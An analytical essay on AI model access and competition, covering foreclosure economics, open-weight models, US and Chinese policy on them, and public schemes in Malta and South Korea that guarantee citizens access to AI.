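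Claude Code did well even though its competitors could rent the same models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a study of how AI suppliers might disadvantage their customers, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion by February 2026 and its share of the market for AI programming tools at 54 percent.

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks developers may not stay so generous. In July 2026, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, he described three situations:

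- If one or two developers have a long lead over everyone else, they should sell their models at a high markup.
- If several developers are practically tied, the models themselves will earn little, and the money is in products built on top of them.
- If a developer has a narrow lead, its best move may be to "pull up the ladder": keep the best model, and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older ones.

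Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead. He expected five to seven developers to be near the front before long, because of open-weight models from China and spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can afford to earn little from AI itself. If prices were going to fall anyway, the two leaders could keep their best models for themselves and give up only income they were about to lose. He also pointed to products they already had, such as Claude Design and the version of ChatGPT that includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

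His reasoning is convincing for developers that are tied. It is less clear that a developer with a long lead should sell. The lead raises the price it can charge for access, but also raises the value of being the only user and gives it time to build a business. The 100-and-30 example suggests that such a developer would sell to industries it couldn't enter and withhold the model from those it could.

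A developer with a narrow lead may not have time to profit from keeping its model to itself. If it needs eight months to build a product and find customers, but rivals match its model after four, its exclusive period ends before it has sold anything. Entering a market before rivals catch up seems possible in software, where the model can write most of the product, but unlikely in insurance or medicine.

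### Two formal models

Economists speak of foreclosure when a supplier refuses or degrades an input that its customers need to compete with it. Besanson models the degrading kind. One developer sells API access to a number of app makers and also has an app of its own. The quality of an app, Q, depends on the service it gets from the model, q, and on the app maker's own effort, e:

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

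The share of quality that comes from the model is α. Service means speed, reliability and features, and the developer can set it higher for its own app than for everyone else's. App makers see the terms and decide whether to buy, and consumers then choose among the apps by quality and price. The developer earns the most when the gap between the service it gives itself and the service it gives others is

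gap = (1/γ) × { αmS[(1 − S) + s] − pρη/q }

where m is the profit margin on the developer's app, S is that app's market share and s is the share of each rival app. The price of API access is p, the probability that a rival buys it is ρ, and η measures how sharply that probability falls when the service gets worse. The last symbol, γ, is the cost of providing good service, and the q here is the service that rivals get.

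The first term inside the braces is what the developer gains by drawing users away from rival apps. The second is the API revenue it loses when rivals give up or go elsewhere. If the gain is larger than the loss, the developer profits from giving rivals worse service. It therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own app is very profitable, and less when it charges a lot for access and its customers can easily leave. This is the same comparison as 70 against 30, except that the developer can make the service worse without cutting it off.

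Besanson applies this to real companies and gets a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, on a scale where perfect service is 1. These figures deserve little weight. Besanson chose several inputs by judgement and presents the results as a rough comparison of risks. The figures also don't follow from the formula. With the values given for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 rivals), the formula's first part can't exceed 0.084, even before subtracting lost API revenue. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

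Two extensions come closer to the worry about hoarding. In one, app makers have already built their products around a model and would find it expensive to switch. The developer's best plan is to treat them well at first, then let the service slip until staying is only about as good as leaving. Some programmers suspected this in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to get worse shortly before its successor came out. Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power elsewhere, and Besanson lists several innocent explanations, including a shortage of capacity.

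The other extension covers a developer that reserves its strongest model for chosen partners. The gain from foreclosure grows with the gap between that model and the one other customers can use, and with the share of customers left out. Besanson's example is Mythos Preview, which about a dozen partners could use in April 2026 while roughly 95 percent of Anthropic's paying customers could not. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, which both compete with Anthropic, so shutting out competitors doesn't explain the list very well. Anthropic gave safety reasons for limiting access.

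According to Besanson, the advantage from a reserved AI model lasts for as long as the developer refuses to release it. That follows only because the analysis includes a single developer. Another developer may release an equally good model, which would end the advantage. Besanson acknowledges the omission and leaves competition between developers to later work. Many businesses now use software that switches between several developers' models, which makes it harder for any one developer to exploit its customers.

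Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, do include a second developer. They study openness, meaning how much a developer helps others adapt its model, from good documentation to downloadable weights. In the first of two periods, an established developer sets a fee and a level of openness for one app maker. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the app maker chooses between the two developers.

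Openness makes the app cheaper to build, so people use it more and the developer collects more fees. But published tools and methods also make it easier for the app maker to move to the rival's model later. Experience that is useful only with the first model discourages the app maker from switching. If k is the strength of this learning, the app maker stays when k times the quality of its first app is at least as large as the developer's openness.

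That leaves the developer with three sensible strategies. Under "Harvest" it charges a high fee with full openness and accepts that the customer will leave. Under "Defend" it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. Under "Dominate" it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that it can still be fairly open. The table shows the results for each strategy, using values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, where full openness is 1.5. The last column shows what happens if the developer and the app maker merge and use only their own model.

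| Learning, k | Best strategy | Openness | App quality, period 1 then 2 | App quality after a merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 10.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 | 1.7, then 7.5 | 6.3, then 14.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 5.1, then 12.9 | 6.3, then 16.0 |

A developer may therefore close its model when its customers become worth keeping, and open it again once they are firmly attached. The merger column shows that a developer's move into applications doesn't necessarily hurt the public. A merged firm charges itself no fee, so it puts more work into the app. Users gain in both periods when learning is strong, but when learning is weak they lose in the second period, because the firm no longer switches to the rival's model, which would have been cheaper to adapt.

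But this model can't show whether a developer would shut out companies that compete with its app, because it contains only one app maker. It also assumes that all developers' AI models are equally capable, so no developer has a better one to keep for itself. Neither Besanson nor Xu and colleagues include distillation or an AI model that speeds up research, though speeding up research may be a developer's strongest reason not to share.

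### Why developers may go on selling

The most obvious reply is that these companies make much of their money by selling access. Besanson gives Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026 as $30 billion, with about 80 percent from business customers and the API. If Anthropic kept its best model to itself and those customers left for a competitor, it would have to replace up to $24 billion a year with revenue from markets where it had never worked. OpenAI would risk less because about two-thirds of its revenue came from ChatGPT, which it could continue to offer even if it closed the API.

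Kantrowitz agrees that hoarding would "likely demolish" API revenue, and calls this a real concern for companies about to go public. Anthropic later did so, in November 2026. Its shareholders would see lost sales in the next quarterly report, while profits from new products might take years to appear. But going public doesn't commit a company to selling access. Shareholders would want it to keep the model if that earned more, and Kantrowitz himself thinks hoarding could please investors, so this reply depends on the one about revenue.

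Rival suppliers are a stronger obstacle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese industry analysis, counts 21 changes in 39 months at the top of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, and no one stayed there longer than five months. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price in June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent. In the earlier example, someone else will usually supply the owner's rival before long, so the owner will lose its 70 whether it sells or not.

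In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues hoped that competition would come from a single "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, giving its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta has partly done this. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that in October Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. Even the company with the most to gain from openness kept its best model closed, though Patience argues that open models limit what other companies can charge even if few customers switch to them.

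The same competition can also make selling less attractive. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) noted that frontier models' share of all tokens had slipped from 53 percent in August to the mid-40s, and that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheap Luna model by more than 80 percent. He concluded that models had become a commodity and that developers should control the products through which people use them. If the fee in the example falls from 30 to 5, a developer gives up little by refusing to sell. It gains from refusing only while its lead lasts, but during that time it has less reason to share than before.

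In an interview that Kantrowitz quotes, Sam Altman said of OpenAI's best AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called the concentration of power with AI terrifying. Like his published principles, this is a statement of intention. Employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to question the policy of sharing it widely, and many think their most capable internal models are unsafe to release, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

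Altman could also keep his promise while withholding the model from competitors. OpenAI could put its strongest model in ChatGPT, where a billion people could ask it questions, and stop selling it through the API. Ordinary users would lose very little. But an accounting software company might have to compete with an OpenAI accounting product that runs on a model the company can't rent.

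## The case that downloadable models are the only secure form of access

An accounting company that rents its model can lose access if the developer starts selling accounting software. If the company downloads an open-weight model instead, it has a file on its own machines. Nobody else can delete that file, raise its price or switch it off for people of one nationality. Supporters of open weights argue that this is the only secure form of access, because every other kind lasts only as long as a provider or a government allows.

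### What a copy protects against

When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer. Alibaba could not cut off Airbnb in the same way, and the Alibaba models that Airbnb uses would keep running even if Alibaba went bankrupt. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

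*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds an argument about privacy. A customer who rents a model has only the provider's promises, or "parchment guarantees", about what happens to the customer's data. If the model runs on the customer's own servers, the data never leaves them. The customer can also change the model. For instance, a hospital could train it further on patients' notes without sending them to OpenAI. Such adaptation is already common. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen alone.

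AI Frontiers also argues that auditors can examine an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. How thoroughly they can do so depends on what the developer publishes. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and the training data. Without the data, an auditor has no record of what the model was trained on. Still, an auditor who has the weights can run any test as often as necessary on a model that stays the same, whereas the provider of a rented model can change it overnight.

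In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski is more concerned about who gets to decide. He objects to Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 because "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most important work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and thinks they are a reason for more independent researchers to study the best models.

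Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close. Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols and a web that anyone could build on without permission. The comparison shows how much others can build on a free foundation, but leaves open who would pay for one. A protocol costs little to write and becomes more useful to its inventor as others adopt it, whereas a frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's estimate, and gives its owner less of an advantage once others have it.

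He therefore proposes a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund it, with enough chips for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He concedes that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest companies, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

### What it costs to run an open model

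Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Rounding each weight to half a byte loses a little accuracy and reduces the file to 500 gigabytes. The computer should have enough fast memory to hold the whole file, but a typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes.

Two linked desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory could hold the model at home. To generate each token, they must read 32 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes. If their memory delivers 800 gigabytes a second, they can generate at most 50 tokens a second, and perhaps 20 in practice. We assume that the pair costs $20,000, lasts four years and draws half a kilowatt while working, and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

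A hosting company would use something like a server with eight H100 chips. Together the chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, and loading the model leaves 140 for open conversations. That might be enough for 250 short conversations at a time, each getting 20 tokens a second. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the server costs $20 an hour. The table compares the two set-ups over a 30-day month.

| Set-up | Cost a month | Tokens written a month | Cost per million tokens |
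|---|---|---|---|
| Two desktops, used two hours a day | $421 | 4.32 million | $97 |
| Two desktops, used day and night | $471 | 51.8 million | $9 |
| Rented server, 5 conversations at a time | $14,400 | 259 million | $56 |
| Rented server, 250 conversations at a time | $14,400 | 13 billion | $1.11 |

Most of the cost is hardware, so the cost per token depends mainly on how busy the machines are. Someone who uses the desktops for two hours a day pays more than twice as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra costs through its API, and gets a weaker model. Running an agent around the clock makes each token much cheaper. However, these figures exclude the time the machines spend reading, and two desktops would be very slow to read a long legal file.

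For most people, then, sharing a server is the sensible way to use a large open model. A host whose machines are busy half the time has costs of about $2.22 per million tokens and might charge $3. Moonshot itself charged $2.50 for Kimi K2 in 2025. At $3 per million, $20 buys 6.7 million tokens, compared with half a million from GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

But someone who uses a host depends on a provider again, one that can see the customer's data, raise its prices or close the account. The customer's protection is that any other company can run the same file, so leaving one host doesn't mean losing the model. People who want a model that nobody can take away but don't have $20,000 need a much smaller one. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

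### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

A downloaded model doesn't improve unless its user trains it further, and within a year or two the user will probably want a newer one. Publishing one model doesn't oblige a developer to publish the next, so how secure this form of access is depends on whether companies continue to have reasons to give their models away.

Some developers publish their models' weights because they sell something else. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but charges businesses to run the models on its cloud, as Xu and colleagues point out. A chip maker such as Nvidia benefits from any free model that gives people a reason to buy chips. A company that trails the leader may also publish because few people would pay for its model, while a free one can attract programmers who would otherwise build on the leader's. Publishing also helps with hiring, since many researchers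 want outsiders to see and use their work.

Governments can have their own reasons to promote open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, a US congressional advisory body thinks openness lets Chinese developers innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips.

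Most of the commercial reasons to publish a model weaken when a company takes the lead. Suppose a trailing company would lose $50 million a year in API sales by publishing its model, because other hosts could then offer it more cheaply, but would gain $200 million in cloud business. It would be better off publishing. If the same company then builds the best model in the world, it might sell $4 billion of access a year and lose most of that by publishing. The extra cloud business would have to be twenty times as large to make up for the loss. Publishing would also let every rival run, study and alter the best model. Companies whose models are not the best therefore have the strongest reason to publish, which helps explain why open models usually lag.

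Meta's behaviour fits this only partly. It released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, and had described open source as a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". Xu and colleagues report that in April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead, so Meta evidently didn't need the best model before it stopped publishing weights. It may have needed only one good enough to sell. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, but only after releasing a stronger closed model. OpenAI had done something similar in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss two days before releasing GPT-5 as a closed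 model.

The main Chinese developers have shared more of their models, as one would expect of companies that are behind. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 that July. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer compared the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest open-weight model with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. But in 2025 Alibaba offered its largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API. The committees also found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If these companies need to make a profit, or if one of them overtakes the Americans, they will have the same reason as Meta did to stop releasing their models.

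A law that forced leading developers to share more could backfire. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a full-openness rule can end the "Dominate" strategy, because the app maker can switch to a rival so easily that a low fee no longer keeps it. The developer then raises its fee, the app maker puts less work into its first product, and users can lose more from this than they gain later. The problem can disappear if what the app maker learned with the first model is also useful with the second. The analysis also leaves out the risk that a developer forced to give away its best model would spend less on building the next one.

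### The House report on Chinese models

Governments can also restrict downloadable models, and they have a safety reason to do so, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce at a lower cost. The United States and China, which the Trivium China Podcast describes as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline", are both considering stricter rules, though for different reasons.

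In Washington, the concern is dependence on China. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their finding that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

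The committees used Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, as examples. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 families of Chinese models, which was its threshold for substantial use. Because the weights are free, the amount these companies pay Chinese developers is almost no indication of how much they rely on those developers' models.

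The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only weakly. The company told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most others almost immediately. A company that has copied a model also doesn't need parts or repairs from China, so it depends on Chinese developers mainly for the next version. The committees have a better argument about how models behave. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, a fault that a company could easily miss.

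*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would also get an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These recommendations aren't law, and they wouldn't delete any models already downloaded. But a software company that hoped to sell to the government would have a strong reason to avoid Chinese models in all its products, and most of the best downloadable models are currently Chinese.

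The chairmen want an American programme to build models that companies can download and adapt, so they don't oppose open weights as such. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. Users would lose little if Congress funded good American models before restricting Chinese ones, but some would have to go back to renting access to models if the restrictions came first.

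### China's draft export controls

Beijing's proposal would affect what Chinese companies can publish. On October 16, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The ministries asked for comments by November 15. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so the controls wouldn't affect the Qwen models that Airbnb has downloaded.

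For new releases, a ministry spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that a company that wants to open-source restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence, approved more or less as soon as it applies. Most open releases could therefore continue, but the developer of a restricted model would need a licence to publish it. The draft list bans the export of other technologies altogether, including the use of AI to generate malicious code.

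Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives the thresholds for large models, as described by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The ability threshold matters most to people who rely on downloads, because it would apply to the best Chinese models however small and cheap they became. The account also reported a ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data".

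The draft treats installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers as an export, but not selling the same customer access through an API or an app. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep control, since a company in China can close an API account but can't retrieve a file. Beijing therefore regulates local installation, which supporters of open weights consider the most secure form of access, more closely than API access.

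The ministry presents the open-source rules as encouragement, and so far it has acted that way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and received open-source and overseas licensing rights within about a week, according to the same CCTV-linked account. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. If it did, Airbnb could keep its current version of Qwen indefinitely but would have to find its next model elsewhere.

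## The case that governments must guarantee access

OpenAI can change its free plan, Alibaba can stop publishing Qwen, and the Chinese government can refuse a licence. Supporters of a public guarantee argue that only a law or public funding can make access a right, as happened with schooling. Companies also serve people according to what those people, or advertisers, will pay, so the people worth least to a company have the least secure access.

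South Korea has acted on this argument more than any other government. According to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), South Korean officials compare the ability to use AI with knowing arithmetic or Hangeul, the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divides. The argument gets stronger as governments adopt AI. If an AI agent can find the benefits a person qualifies for and fill in the forms, people without an agent may miss out on money the law already grants them.

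A guarantee needs somebody who must provide the AI and somebody who pays for it. The main proposals differ on both.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who is bound | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions bought for everyone | Taxpayers | The developer, until the contract ends | A floor |
| A personal share of computing power | Taxpayers or developers | Whoever runs the chips | A floor that rises with capacity |
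| Publicly funded models | Taxpayers | The bodies or contractors that run them | A floor, as good as the models |
| A duty to serve | Other customers, through prices | Every provider the law covers | Equal terms, plus a floor if the law sets one |
| Competition law on essential inputs | The business that buys access | A dominant developer | Fair terms for competitors |

None of these provides parity, because each leaves richer customers free to buy more.

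### Subscriptions for a whole country

Malta was the first country to try this. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan, to all Maltese citizens (OpenAI, 2026). People who finish a free online course on AI can choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft package that includes its Copilot assistant (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*).

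The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks, and that 15,839 finished it and received a subscription. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* puts Malta's population at about 575,000, so roughly 5.6 percent had earned a subscription. The share of eligible people is a little higher because children under 14 can't take part.

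The public doesn't know what Malta pays OpenAI because the government refused to publish their agreement, calling it commercially sensitive. It offered to show the agreement in confidence to the opposition member of parliament who had asked for it. At list price, a year of ChatGPT Plus would cost $7.7 million for 32,000 people and $138 million for the whole population. The first subscriptions will run out in mid-2027 unless the government renews them or their holders start paying. Until Malta commits to more than one year, its scheme resembles a long free trial that gives OpenAI thousands of potential customers who are used to the paid product.

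In May 2025 many news outlets reported that the United Arab Emirates would give every resident ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI had promised only to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and it called the Maltese deal a world first, which suggests the giveaway never happened. The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a public AI programme, AiNative, but The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026) describes it as training for citizens, residents and government employees.

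Other governments have offered free access to particular groups. Estonia gave ChatGPT to nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades as part of a national experiment on how AI changes schooling, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. Pupils were already using chatbots for schoolwork, so a ban looked unrealistic. Malaysia has offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). These schemes are affordable partly because they exclude most of the population.

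A larger country would face a much larger bill. At list price, a $20 monthly plan for 50 million adults costs $12 billion a year, and a $200 monthly plan costs $120 billion. South Korea, with about 52 million people, budgeted roughly 728 trillion won for its central government in 2026, or $520 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar. The $20 plan would take 2.3 percent of a budget that size, and the $200 plan would take 23 percent.

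A government would probably pay less than this, because it could bargain for a discount and agree to pay only for people who use the service. If 5.6 percent of the 50 million adults signed up, as in Malta, the $20 plan would cost about $670 million, but only because most people had gone without. Some of the money would also replace private spending. If 4 million of the adults already subscribed, that would account for nearly $1 billion of the $12 billion.

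The cost also depends on how far the guaranteed AI may lag behind the best model. If the best service costs $200 a month and prices fall tenfold a year, giving 50 million adults AI that is one year old would cost $12 billion a year, and AI that is two years old would cost $1.2 billion. At Zhu's much slower rate of decline, the two-year-old AI would cost more than $41 billion a year. A government that fixed the lag in law would therefore commit itself to a cost that depends on uncertain future prices.

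### South Korea builds its own service

South Korea has decided to fund a free AI service based mostly on Korean models. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will launch it on December 15, 2026 under the brand "AI for all" (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026). The science ministry chose them from six applicants. The government is providing 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026 and will pay part of the running costs from 2027 (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026).

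The ministry gave half the points for applicants' presentations to accessibility and plans to attract users, and only 30 percent to quality, stability and security, according to 김 (2026), *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. SK Telecom plans to let people use its service by phone call and text message, which should help older people who struggle with apps. It is also connecting the service to government systems so that the service can issue 83 kinds of certificates. Kakao is putting its version inside the messaging app that much of the country already uses.

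The rules require essential functions to be free and unlimited, but let companies charge for specialised or advanced functions or put advertisements in them (안, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*). At least half of model use must go to independently trained Korean models, and at least 30 percent to models from other Korean companies. Operators may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean ones do badly, such as very difficult reasoning. Pranab Baruah, a policy expert whom Han quotes, calls the scheme "essentially an industrial policy". Korean industry seems to see it that way too. After the National Assembly's budget session on December 2, companies and academics urged the government to create early demand for Korean AI (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

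The preference for Korean models protects users from a foreign cut-off like the one that interrupted Fable 5 in June, but it may also give them weaker AI. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the service had reached 90 percent of the performance of foreign paid versions (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). That figure means little unless one knows which versions and tests he had in mind. In August Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, judged from benchmarks and user evaluations that the country's models could not yet compete with foreign ones.

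The service also overlaps with AI services Koreans already use. The ministry counts about 23 million generative AI users in the country, 21 million of them on free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT. It objected that the free versions limit daily use, but OpenAI lifted its limit on everyday text conversations in August, the month the ministry chose the service's operators. So for many users, the main gain will be the connection to public services.

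Whether the new service can stay unlimited depends on chips. In July Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated how many people 256 B200s could serve:

- Each chip writes about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Together they write 2.56 million a second, or 221 billion a day.
- If demand at the busiest time is six times the average, the chips can be fully busy only at the peak, and the usable total is about 37 billion tokens a day.
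- If each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens for each, that is enough for 18.4 million people.

By the same arithmetic, 2,000 chips could serve 144 million people, almost three times the population. The ministry plans to rent about 2,000 chips in 2027, but one of its officials expects them to handle only 10 million daily users (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The ministry therefore seems to allow each user about 14 times as much computing power as Nam did. This is sensible because SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion weights and people's conversations may be much longer than four short answers.

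Two thousand chips still wouldn't be enough to give everyone an agent for long tasks. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens per task, the chips could complete about 2.9 million tasks a day even at Llama's speed, or one for each Korean every 18 days. The government wants to provide "one agent for every citizen" from 2027, so the permission to charge for advanced functions may matter a great deal.

The proposed 2027 budget for the service is 250 billion won, or about $18 a year for each of the 10 million expected users, and the Korean operators must also put in their own money. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year. The same proposal includes 5.6 trillion won, 22 times the service's budget, for developing top-level models and technology. Of that, 3.85 trillion is for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips.

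President Lee Jae Myung has also suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service heavily, because their use would help to improve it. Most companies discourage heavy use by free users. The dividend would recognise that users' data has value, but paying people to use the service more would also exhaust its computing capacity sooner.

The guarantee also depends on companies choosing to take part, because the government didn't oblige any of them to. Three wanted the work, but Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, decided not to join, reportedly because the returns looked poor and it would have had to use other companies' models. A future parliament could also stop funding the guarantee.

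### A share of the computing power

In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might bring "universal basic compute" rather than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

To guarantee access, someone would first have to reserve computing capacity. Suppose a country's data centres can write 100 trillion tokens a day and a law sets aside a tenth of that. Divided among 50 million people, that is 200,000 tokens a day each, enough for an agent to complete two substantial tasks. Divided among 8.2 billion people, it is about 1,200 tokens each, or one long answer. Taxpayers would pay if the government bought the capacity. If developers had to provide it for free, they would bear the cost and pass on what they could to other customers.

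A share has an advantage over a subscription because it grows when new data centres open, without another vote. But if people can sell their shares, many who are short of money will. The buyers will be those who can earn the most from extra tokens, such as the bank with its agents in Leicht's picture of full servers. The poor would get some income, which they might well prefer, but use of AI would quickly become unequal again. If people can't sell, some shares will go unused while others run out. Falling token prices would also shrink the income from selling shares, so a plan that began as a substitute for a cash payment could end up providing very little money.

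### A duty to serve everyone

OpenAI writes that intelligence should be available like electricity, for people to use "as much as they need". Unlike OpenAI, an electricity company normally has a legal duty to connect any household in its area that pays the standard charges, and a regulator must approve those charges. In return, the company usually gets a local monopoly and prices that cover its costs.

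The United Kingdom has such a law for broadband, which sets a minimum standard. Since 2020, people who can't get a connection of 10 megabits a second have had a right to request one. In most of the country, BT must build it if the work costs no more than £3,400, and above that the household can pay the excess. Because the law specifies the company, the speed and the cost limit, customers can tell when BT has broken it. But 10 megabits a second is already slow by the standards of most cities, and a regulator would have to update a standard for AI at least once a year.

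The Communications Act of 1934 requires American telephone carriers to provide service on reasonable request and forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from giving its own accounting product faster service than a rival's. It wouldn't make the service affordable, and it wouldn't apply to a model the developer doesn't sell unless the law also covered internal use.

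A duty to serve is hard to meet when there aren't enough chips. If customers want 150 units of computing power and a developer has 100, it can raise the price until demand falls by a third, or cut everyone's allowance by a third. Raising the price favours the rich, while cutting allowances equally treats a student's chat and a hospital's urgent work alike, unless the regulator decides whose work comes first. A developer might also leave a small country that demanded service below cost, since OpenAI, unlike a telephone company such as BT, has no local cable network to leave behind.

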